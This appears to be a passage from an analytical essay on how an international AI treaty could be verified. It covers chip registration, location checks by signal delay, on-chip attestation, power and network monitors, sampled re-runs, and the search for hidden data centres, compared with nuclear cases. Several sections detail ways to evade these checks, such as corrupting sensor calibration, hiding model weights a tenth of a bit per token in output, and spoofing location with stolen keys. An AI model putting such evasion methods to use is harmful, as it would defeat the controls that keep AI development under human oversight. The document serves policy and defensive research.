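Missing 1.5% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have meant missing 300,000 H100-equivalents. Missing the same share at the start of 2029 would mean missing 3 million. The absolute number matters more than the share, because the compute needed to train a given model doesn't rise as the world buys more chips, and it falls as algorithms improve.

Faster chip production would make the problem grow faster. To go from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later, the stock must grow about 2.15-fold a year, close to the 2.25 in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier forecast by the same group. But Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would bring the stock to about 720 million, and a 1.5% error would be nearly 11 million.

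Once monitors are in the factories, the calculation has two parts:

Hidden chips = share missed at the start × stock at the start + share leaked × later production

Starting early shrinks the first part, because more of the world's chips will have a complete record from the factory onwards. It also gives China less time to prepare. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and a long public negotiation would give it at least a year's warning.

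The second part can become a serious problem under Plan A. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. To keep leaks from the factories below 500,000 in total, monitors could lose track of only about one in 120,000. MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by letting its council limit production.

Governments could start keeping better records before they reach any agreement. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States require cloud providers to identify their customers, partly so that officials can measure how much compute China rents. Beijing could keep a register of Huawei's chips. It would have little reason to show Americans the register today, but it could do so later, and a record made at the time of sale would be more convincing than one officials pieced together during the talks.

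### Surveillance and prices

Many readers of Plan A objected that registering chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Others worried about what they would be able to buy, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, said they would like AI chips at home if they were anywhere near affordable.

Alexander replies that governments already regulate many products this way. He mainly compares it to the regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, pharmacies record each sale, and a month's supply still costs about $14. He admits that doctors and patients put up with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He expects regulation of the chip industry to go from about as burdensome as in the average American industry to more burdensome than in 95% of them. This is a rough guess based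 on his own estimate, a chip expert's and one from the AI model Claude Fable.

He also guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. He says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, so a 5% increase would delay buyers by about seven weeks. That estimate seems reasonable for the cost of registration alone. A cap on production, as in MIRI's draft, could raise prices far more.

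On surveillance, Astral Codex Ten points out that the January 2026 rules on selling chips to China already require similar checks on buyers. But Plan A would extend registration to domestic buyers who have never needed an export licence, which weakens the comparison.

Still, Alexander has the stronger argument about counting. Plan A's declarations cover companies with at least $18 million worth of AI chips, and nobody can learn what people type into a chatbot from a list of serial numbers. The privacy objection is more persuasive against checks on what the chips are doing.

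It also has some force if the rules spread to ordinary computers. Alexander says training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. But if production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A proposes considering redesigning their chips so that they can't train AI, or capping the number of unmodified ones and letting companies trade permits. Alexander suggests this may never be necessary without an AI-driven economic boom, but in Plan A's scenario the economy grows by about 50% in 2032.

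## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Reading the operator's code, data and model weights would show this, but neither country will let the other see them. The methods below are meant to provide trustworthy evidence of how a data centre's chips are used while revealing almost nothing else.

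*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as the operator described it, whether that work complies with the rules, whether the declared chips also did work the operator left out, and whether the country has undeclared data centres. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so a scheme is about as strong as the weakest of them.

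The fourth question requires searching a whole country, while the first three concern sites that inspectors already know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that violators would like to use monitored clusters as well as hidden ones, because the monitored clusters hold most of the compute.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

These checks work only if the chip is still in the data centre where its owner declared it. Inspectors could confirm that remotely by timing a signal. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which shows that the reply came from that chip and no other. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

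300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Signals travel about a third slower through optical fibre than by radio, so a chip on an ordinary network would be within 1,000 km. A careful inspector would still use 1,500 km as the limit, because a cheat could send the signal partly by radio.

If the landmark were in Singapore, this result would rule out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 km away. If it were in Bangkok, the same result would not rule out Yunnan, which is less than 900 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks together can narrow the area. A test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used delays from several known points to rule out nine of 11 false locations, and it accepted the true one.

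The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because anyone can slow a reply down. Honest replies are also sometimes slow, so the inspector has to allow some slack. *5G CATS* (2026) calculates that each millisecond of slack lets a cheat keep the chip about 100 km of fibre farther away than declared.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes other ways to cheat. A private high-speed line can make a distant chip look as close as a correctly declared chip on a slow connection, and an attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements. The worst case is probably theft of a chip's secret key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies as the main security problem. Someone in Malaysia with a copy of the key could respond to location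 checks in place of a chip that is actually in China.

The method also can't detect chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips must be running to reply. But it is cheap by Avellar and Grunewald's estimate, which is under $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

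Requiring chips to sign a random number would also have helped against one trick in the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme. According to the indictment, the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, which could not have signed the number. For owners who won't allow remote signals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random and requiring their delivery to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A treaty would need a neutral place for these checks.

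A treaty also requires more precise chip locations than export controls do, because treaty inspectors want to know that a chip is in a particular building, while American officials mostly want to know that it isn't in China. A nearby landmark could help inspectors check, since a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 15 km. For governments that prefer to keep exact locations private, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that proves only that it is inside an allowed area.

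### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a commercial version, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program reports to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from signal delays about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation.

Fleet Intelligence was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would make the program compulsory for neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the program monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia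 has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

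Accounts differ on how much the bill required at that point. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for "mechanisms that implement location verification", using whatever techniques are feasible at the time. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the committee's text did not require companies to add tracking or remote shut-off technology, and that it accepted existing security practices.

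By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Since either would be enough, a company might comply by keeping better records, without any signal from the chip.

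As of early December, neither chamber has passed the final defence act, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The law would cover exported American chips but not chips inside the United States or those Huawei makes, which together are most of what a treaty would have to check.

### Reporting built into the chip

The chip itself is the best source of evidence about what it computes. Baker and colleagues propose using three security features that many chips already have in some form. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. A secret key lets that software sign its records. *Confidential Computing* keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. An inspector could therefore run a test on a model without seeing the weights, and the developer could not see or rig the test.

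Together, these would let a chip produce a signed record of the code it ran and the model it used. The inspector would receive either the record or only a verdict on whether it complied. This method could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any of the others.

It is also the hardest to secure, because the owner has the chip in its own building and may have a national laboratory's help in taking it apart. If current chips can't withstand that, they must be replaced with better ones, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take at least two years to develop.

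A faster option is to put a separate secure processor beside each existing chip. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and control which other chips that chip communicates with. If someone tried to open the processor's enclosure, it could destroy the chip.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would allow its Executive Council to switch chips off remotely if inspectors could not verify compliance.

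### Sensors on the power cable

Inspectors can learn something about what a chip is doing without trusting the chip, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test of this on one Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle), with no examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else.

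Kimpson then hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran live inference for less than half an hour, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy chip would cause false alarms.

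The weak point is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the program missed the best-disguised run, with no sign of a fault. An operator who slipped in a minute and a half of training while inspectors were calibrating the sensor could therefore keep it from detecting well-disguised training later. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own. Nuclear inspectors who compare warheads with a reference warhead face a similar problem, because they must first be sure that the reference is real.

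Two earlier trials in 2026 took the opposite approach and taught a program to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using data from the chips themselves. When the operator diluted a light form of training that updates only a small part of a model, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first trial and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a second test, but the drop shows the danger of preparing only for the tricks one expects.

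None of this has reached the scale a treaty needs. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the cheating in the test did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing their behaviour together, as chips would in a large training run.

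### Monitors on network links

A secret model is of limited use if it can never leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a *hash* of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data matches both the hashes and the work the operator declared.

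The operator might try to smuggle a model out by hiding it in ordinary traffic. The gateway therefore overwrites unused fields in each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can carry a hidden message.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers the AI gives to customers. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations, and a cheat can hide about 0.1 bits in each *token*, the chunk of text a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

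200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a cheat could send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. This is a worst case that assumes every chip is busy and the cheat controls all the output. Cankaya and colleagues consider this leakage the main unsolved problem, and it shrinks as operators make their computations exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this, reportedly with little loss of speed.

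Nobody has built the gateway yet. It would stop the results of a secret training run from being taken out, but not the run itself. Inspectors would also need physical monitoring to rule out a hidden radio or an extra cable. To see the training itself, they would need monitors similar to the gateway on the links between the chips.

### Limits that permit inference

Restricting those internal links could also prevent large training runs without looking at the data. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas chips used to answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

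A rough calculation shows the difference. A token carries about 17 bits of information. If each of 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, the group needs to send:

128 × 2,000 × 17 ≈ 4.4 million bits per second

Sending one full update for a one-terabyte model at that speed would take about 21 days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. But online services usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If inspectors set the limit high enough for the wrapped text, the same update would take less than six hours, so the wrapping should happen outside the group.

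Developers can also compress training updates or exchange them less often, and research on training across distant data centres makes both easier. As those methods improve, inspectors would have to keep lowering the bandwidth limit, which would eventually interfere with ordinary services. Image and video services already need more bandwidth than text services.

The protection this limit gives depends on how large a training run the treaty bans. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a group of 128 H100s would need about 400 years for the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run estimated for the largest models of 2026, but under four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's ban. The limit also does not restrict research that needs no large training run.

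### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could check an operator's records more directly by repeating some of the work. The operator logs each job as it happens, including the code, the data and any random numbers, and gives inspectors hashes of the log. For a training run, the operator also saves the model at regular intervals. Inspectors later choose records at random, and a secure facility repeats that work. For training, the facility starts from one saved version of the model and checks that repeating the work produces the next version.

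The arithmetic is the same as for sampling serial numbers. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya and colleagues give the case of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same percentage of cheating. But if China had 30 million declared H100-equivalents in 2029, 0.1% of them would be 30,000, enough to perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

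Inspectors would need about 2.3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread evenly across a year of that country's records. Bandwidth limits would help a great deal, because they stop a cheater from combining small slices of time on scattered chips.

Sampling also can't find a job that the operator never logged. To detect one, inspectors compare the chip-hours available at a site with the chip-hours used by its verified jobs. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and its verified jobs account for 7 million. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just over half of MIRI's limit, so two such months would be enough to exceed it. Power sensors could show whether the chips were idle during the unaccounted hours.

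Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might design code and data to make a partial re-run look correct when the full job was something else. They list this problem as unsolved.

### A data centre both sides trust

The facility that re-runs a developer's work would hold the most valuable secrets in the industry. Baker and colleagues propose using small clusters whose physical security both governments can confirm. The developer would send in its model, code and data, and the inspectors would send in their tests. The clusters could receive large amounts of information but release little more than a verdict, such as "complies" or "does not comply".

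The same facility could test a model for dangerous abilities, which would support the lighter agreements on release as well as the strict ones on training. Using a secure building can prove that a developer ran an evaluation on the right model, but a poor evaluation could still miss the danger.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the building or the processors, and that a verdict might contain hidden information. Limiting verdicts to a few agreed words would reduce the risk of hidden information but make a false accusation harder to answer, because the accused developer would want to see the evidence.

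### The six-layer scheme

None of these methods is reliable enough to verify a treaty alone, and a determined state would look for weaknesses in whichever one inspectors chose. Baker and colleagues therefore combine them with three methods that rely on people. They call each method a layer and want inspectors to be able to answer all four of their questions using any single layer, so that a state would have to defeat every layer at once to cheat.

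| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Supplier or owner may have tampered with the chip |
| Monitors on network links | Data exchanged between chips, for comparison with declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | An estimate of total use, with re-running to check the records | Needs trusted clusters and better methods |
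| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without consent | Hard to show to third parties |

The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, one failure could affect several layers. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a flaw in the trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of both the network data and the sensor readings.

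The scheme also targets larger violations than MIRI's draft does. Baker and colleagues designed it to detect thousands of advanced chips running for several months, but two thousand H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The chip features and network monitors might detect activity that small, but the sensors and the people probably would not. The scheme would suit an agreement that covered only the largest models much better.

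### What could start now

Inspectors and cameras could go into declared data centres as soon as governments agreed to admit them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven use inspectors on site and only four use monitoring in or around the chips. Most of the technical methods still need years of work.

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little technical preparation |
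| Location by signal delay | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Network gateway | A few months for a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing technology, no date given (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, plus a year to make and fit (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New AI chips with stronger security | At least two years, before replacing the old ones (Scher and Thiergart) |

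Scher and Thiergart's estimates date from 2024 and assume the work is funded. They include time for engineering and testing but not for settling who gets to build the devices, which could easily take longer.

MIRI's draft addresses the delay by requiring owners to turn off any group of chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off. This works with today's hardware, since an inspector can see whether a rack has power, but it would be extremely expensive if it applied to most of the world's AI chips. Countries signing a treaty in 2027 would have to choose between that cost and weaker checks until better equipment arrived.

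### Backdoors and jointly inspected hardware

Several of these methods depend on China trusting American chips to report on Chinese data centres. Beijing might respond with suspicion, as it did to Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. A *backdoor* is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's location and remote shut-off technology was mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shut-off features.

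Nvidia denied that its processors have tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, and repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software later that year. It also said that the software could only read data, not change how a chip works, and that it planned to publish the code. Publishing the code would let customers check the software but not the processor itself.

The worry is reasonable, though the accusation may have been partly tactical, since Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. A system that proves a chip's location to an American company also gives that company a list of sites, and the channel that updates a chip's software could in principle carry a command to shut it down. If the Chip Security Act passes, Chinese officials will be able to cite an American law, not just a bill, to support their accusation. American inspectors would have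 the same doubts about a Huawei chip's reports on its own use.

The usual proposal is to move the monitoring into separate devices that both governments design and inspect. Engineers from each side would review an open design, then pick finished devices at random, scan their circuits and compare the scans with the design. Matching a scan to a design is still a research problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state, because someone could alter a component during manufacture in ways that are very hard to detect.

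Their own gateway is meant to work without a processor that both governments trust. Each government supplies and trusts its own parts, and simple optical splitters copy the light in the cable so that each can see what the other's parts send. China would see that only hashes went to the American inspectors, and the inspectors would see that nobody had altered the hashes. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

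That helps less at the facility that re-runs the work, because its processors have to handle the secrets. Cankaya and colleagues suggest surrounding untrusted chips there with the same kind of monitors. This would make it hard for a doctored chip to send secrets out, but it would not stop the chip from producing a false verdict.

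## Finding an undeclared data centre

Monitors on chips, cables and power supplies work only where inspectors have installed them. A government that wanted to break an agreement could run some of its chips in an undeclared data centre, and the other side would have to find it before inspectors could install monitors there.

A data centre is hard to keep completely secret. Its chips need a large, steady power supply, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the site needs equipment to remove. Before it opens, builders have to clear the land, put up the building and order transformers, chillers and backup generators. Cables connect it to the outside world, and many people know something about it, from the officials who approved the funding to the security guards.

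These traces get fainter as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how, assuming that each H100 needs about a kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones |
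| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Not at all, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Cooling equipment reveals the largest undeclared data centres because it is unusual on buildings of their size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

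### The power drawn by 500,000 H100-equivalents

The hidden project in Plan A's story has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the figure Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts. If the project used only H100s, it would need:

500,000 × 1.25 kW = 625 MW

Newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computing equipment draws 946 MW. That is about 0.63 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so on similar chips the project would need:

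500,000 × 0.63 kW = 315 MW

The project would therefore draw between a third and two thirds as much power as Colossus 2, and cooling would add to both figures. The lower figure is close to the 300 MW that the original Colossus required in March 2025, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates to the power used by 250,000 households.

That paper also found that computing performance per watt rises about 1.34-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would lower the power requirement to about 130 MW in 2029. But a project that gathered its chips before the deal would have many older ones, so it would probably use more power than that.

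One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue hardware to run today's best models on about 20 watts after 2030. Power use would then not help to find an undeclared data centre. The prediction depends on scaling up laboratory examples, and a search planned for the next few years can reasonably ignore it.

### Satellite and thermal images

If all 500,000 were in one place, satellites would almost certainly photograph the site, which requires nobody's permission. The best evidence on how small a site can be identified from satellite images comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

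Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than finding one in a country the size of China. If a search covered 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have a thousand false leads to check.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images also can't show whether a data centre runs AI, and that data centres may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings except by their cooling. Analysts of nuclear sites have likewise mistaken one kind of building for another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel.

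Thermal images help show whether a building is in use. Chips that run day and night keep a data centre within a narrow temperature range, whereas an office cools down in the evening. SatVu, which sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images reveal when a site starts operating. It markets them to investors, who already know which building to look at. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found that thermal images gave analysts clues they would otherwise have missed at nuclear sites, where the visible signs are subtle and often deliberately obscured.

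Satellite images are most useful alongside other information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates with what the companies had announced, and found that the two didn't match. Epoch AI's analysts also combine sources. In an entry on their public map, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at one site. They based this on gas turbines that looked connected and on Elon Musk's having tweeted about the project. A secret Chinese programme would presumably make fewer public statements that analysts could combine with images.

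By November 2025, Epoch AI's map of AI data centres covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. This is weak evidence of what a government could find, because Epoch AI focused on the largest sites and used only public sources. Still, nobody outside an intelligence agency has yet shown that a search can find most of the world's AI data centres.

Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a country can refuse them entry. For underground sites, sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from digging, and later from pumps and fans. Governments already use such methods to look for tunnels and bunkers. The sensors have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but of little use for a search.

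### Electricity and trade records

A power company could spot a data centre from the site's electricity bills, because the load is large and hardly changes between day and night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

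National electricity statistics would be useless for finding an undeclared data centre. China consumes about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and a 315 MW site running constantly would account for 0.03% of that. Inspectors would need individual customers' records, which belong to Chinese state-owned utilities. A site that generated its own power wouldn't appear in those records, and generating power on site no longer looks especially suspicious now that American companies are building data centres with their own power plants.

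Equipment orders can also help reveal an undeclared data centre. Few manufacturers make the transformers and chillers for a site of several hundred megawatts, and foreign ones could report unusual orders from China. But China makes most of this equipment itself, so its trade data would probably reveal more about the chips than about the building that houses them.

### Intercepted communications, insiders and inspections

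If all the chips are in one building, none of the data they exchange during training has to leave it. The building's other network traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and irregular. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect network monitoring to provide a weak signal at best. An agency might learn more from the phone calls and emails of the officials in charge.

People are harder to control than cables. Suppose 500 people know enough to expose the project, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of telling the other side. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

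1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each person's chance were 0.02%, the result would fall to about 10%. Nobody knows the right number, which would depend on how loyal or frightened the staff were and on what happened to earlier informants. Five of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare protect whistleblowers. A treaty clause may not reassure an engineer in China whose own government runs the project, so an offer of asylum for the engineer's whole family would probably matter more.

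Once inspectors suspect a particular site, they can ask to visit it. Wasil and colleagues caution that governments may find inspections intrusive, and MIRI's draft would let either country block an inspection. Two nuclear cases are discouraging. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to see two suspicious sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the following month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Syria, inspectors reached the site of a suspected reactor in 2008, nine months after Israel bombed it. Syria had already cleared the rubble and put up another building, and it didn't let the inspectors return.

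The inspectors in Syria still found particles of uranium, but chips leave no such residue. A hall with heavy power cables and no computers would be very suspicious, though it wouldn't prove what had been there.

### Published estimates of the chance of detection

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres nobody tries to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They don't attach probabilities, and they describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

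The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates a chance of about 10% that a secret project would reach "TED-AI", the group's term for AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected before 2040. This figure comes from a summary by one of the people behind Plan A, in a discussion of a post by Zvi. The estimate assumes that the project has about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitoring prevents it from secretly using the best legal models for its research.

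That 10% is the chance that a project both stays hidden until 2040 and makes fast enough progress. If a hidden project had a one in three chance of progressing fast enough, the chance of staying hidden would be about 30%. If it were nearly certain to progress fast enough, the chance of staying hidden would be barely above 10%. The combined figure is the right one for deciding whether Plan A is safe enough, but it isn't an estimate of how well inspectors can find a data centre.

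The estimate also assumes a favourable case, in which the United States carries out the plan competently and inspectors get reliable lie detectors before 2040. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. They worry more about the deal itself, which they give a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by 2040.

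The group concludes from the 10% chance of success that a covert project wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain from the deal simply because it slows the United States down, and might run a secret project on the side whatever the odds. The reader seems right about this, since a government might well attempt a project with even worse odds if it expected little punishment for getting caught.

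### Secret nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria

Nobody has ever tried to hide an AI project from treaty inspectors, so the closest test of these numbers is the record on hidden nuclear projects. All three countries below belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of their declared sites.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
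| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and inspectors with unusual powers |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An announcement by an exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside, obtained by Israel |

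The most embarrassing case is Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha while scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings of the same complex. In Syria, American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images before 2007 but couldn't tell what it was for until they saw the photographs. Imagery helped with Fordow, which Iran built into a mountain, but Western agencies also relied on other sources.

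The four sites stayed hidden for about 20 years in total, which works out at one exposure for every five years of hiding. If a site faced that same risk every year, its chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 would be:

e^(−0.2 × 11) ≈ 0.11

That is surprisingly close to Plan A's 10%, so the group's estimate looks reasonable, given that the AI project would also have to progress fast enough. By the same calculation, a site has an 82% chance of staying undetected for its first year and a 55% chance of staying undetected for three. So inspectors may find a site too late even if they are very likely to find it eventually.

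Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and detection could be slower or faster than they suggest. The table leaves out any site that nobody ever found, which makes exposure look quicker than it is. Iraq might have kept its secret for much longer if it hadn't invaded Kuwait. China is also a far larger country than any of these, with much better security services. On the other hand, foreign agencies reportedly knew about Natanz and Fordow well before the public did, and an AI agreement would come with more intrusive inspections than Iraq accepted in the 1980s.

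*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that how well verification worked in the past depended heavily on the rules. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind those sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. Verification of American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties had no known major failures, and it caught the few known attempts at serious violations. An AI agreement would have to check the declared sites of two great powers and also search for undeclared ones.

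A hidden data centre would in most ways be harder to find than a hidden enrichment plant. Few countries have any enrichment plants, so finding one attracts attention, but China has hundreds of legal data centres, and a secret one could look exactly like them. It would probably use more electricity than an enrichment plant, but so many other customers use as much that high consumption is weak evidence.

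### Finding sites or following chips

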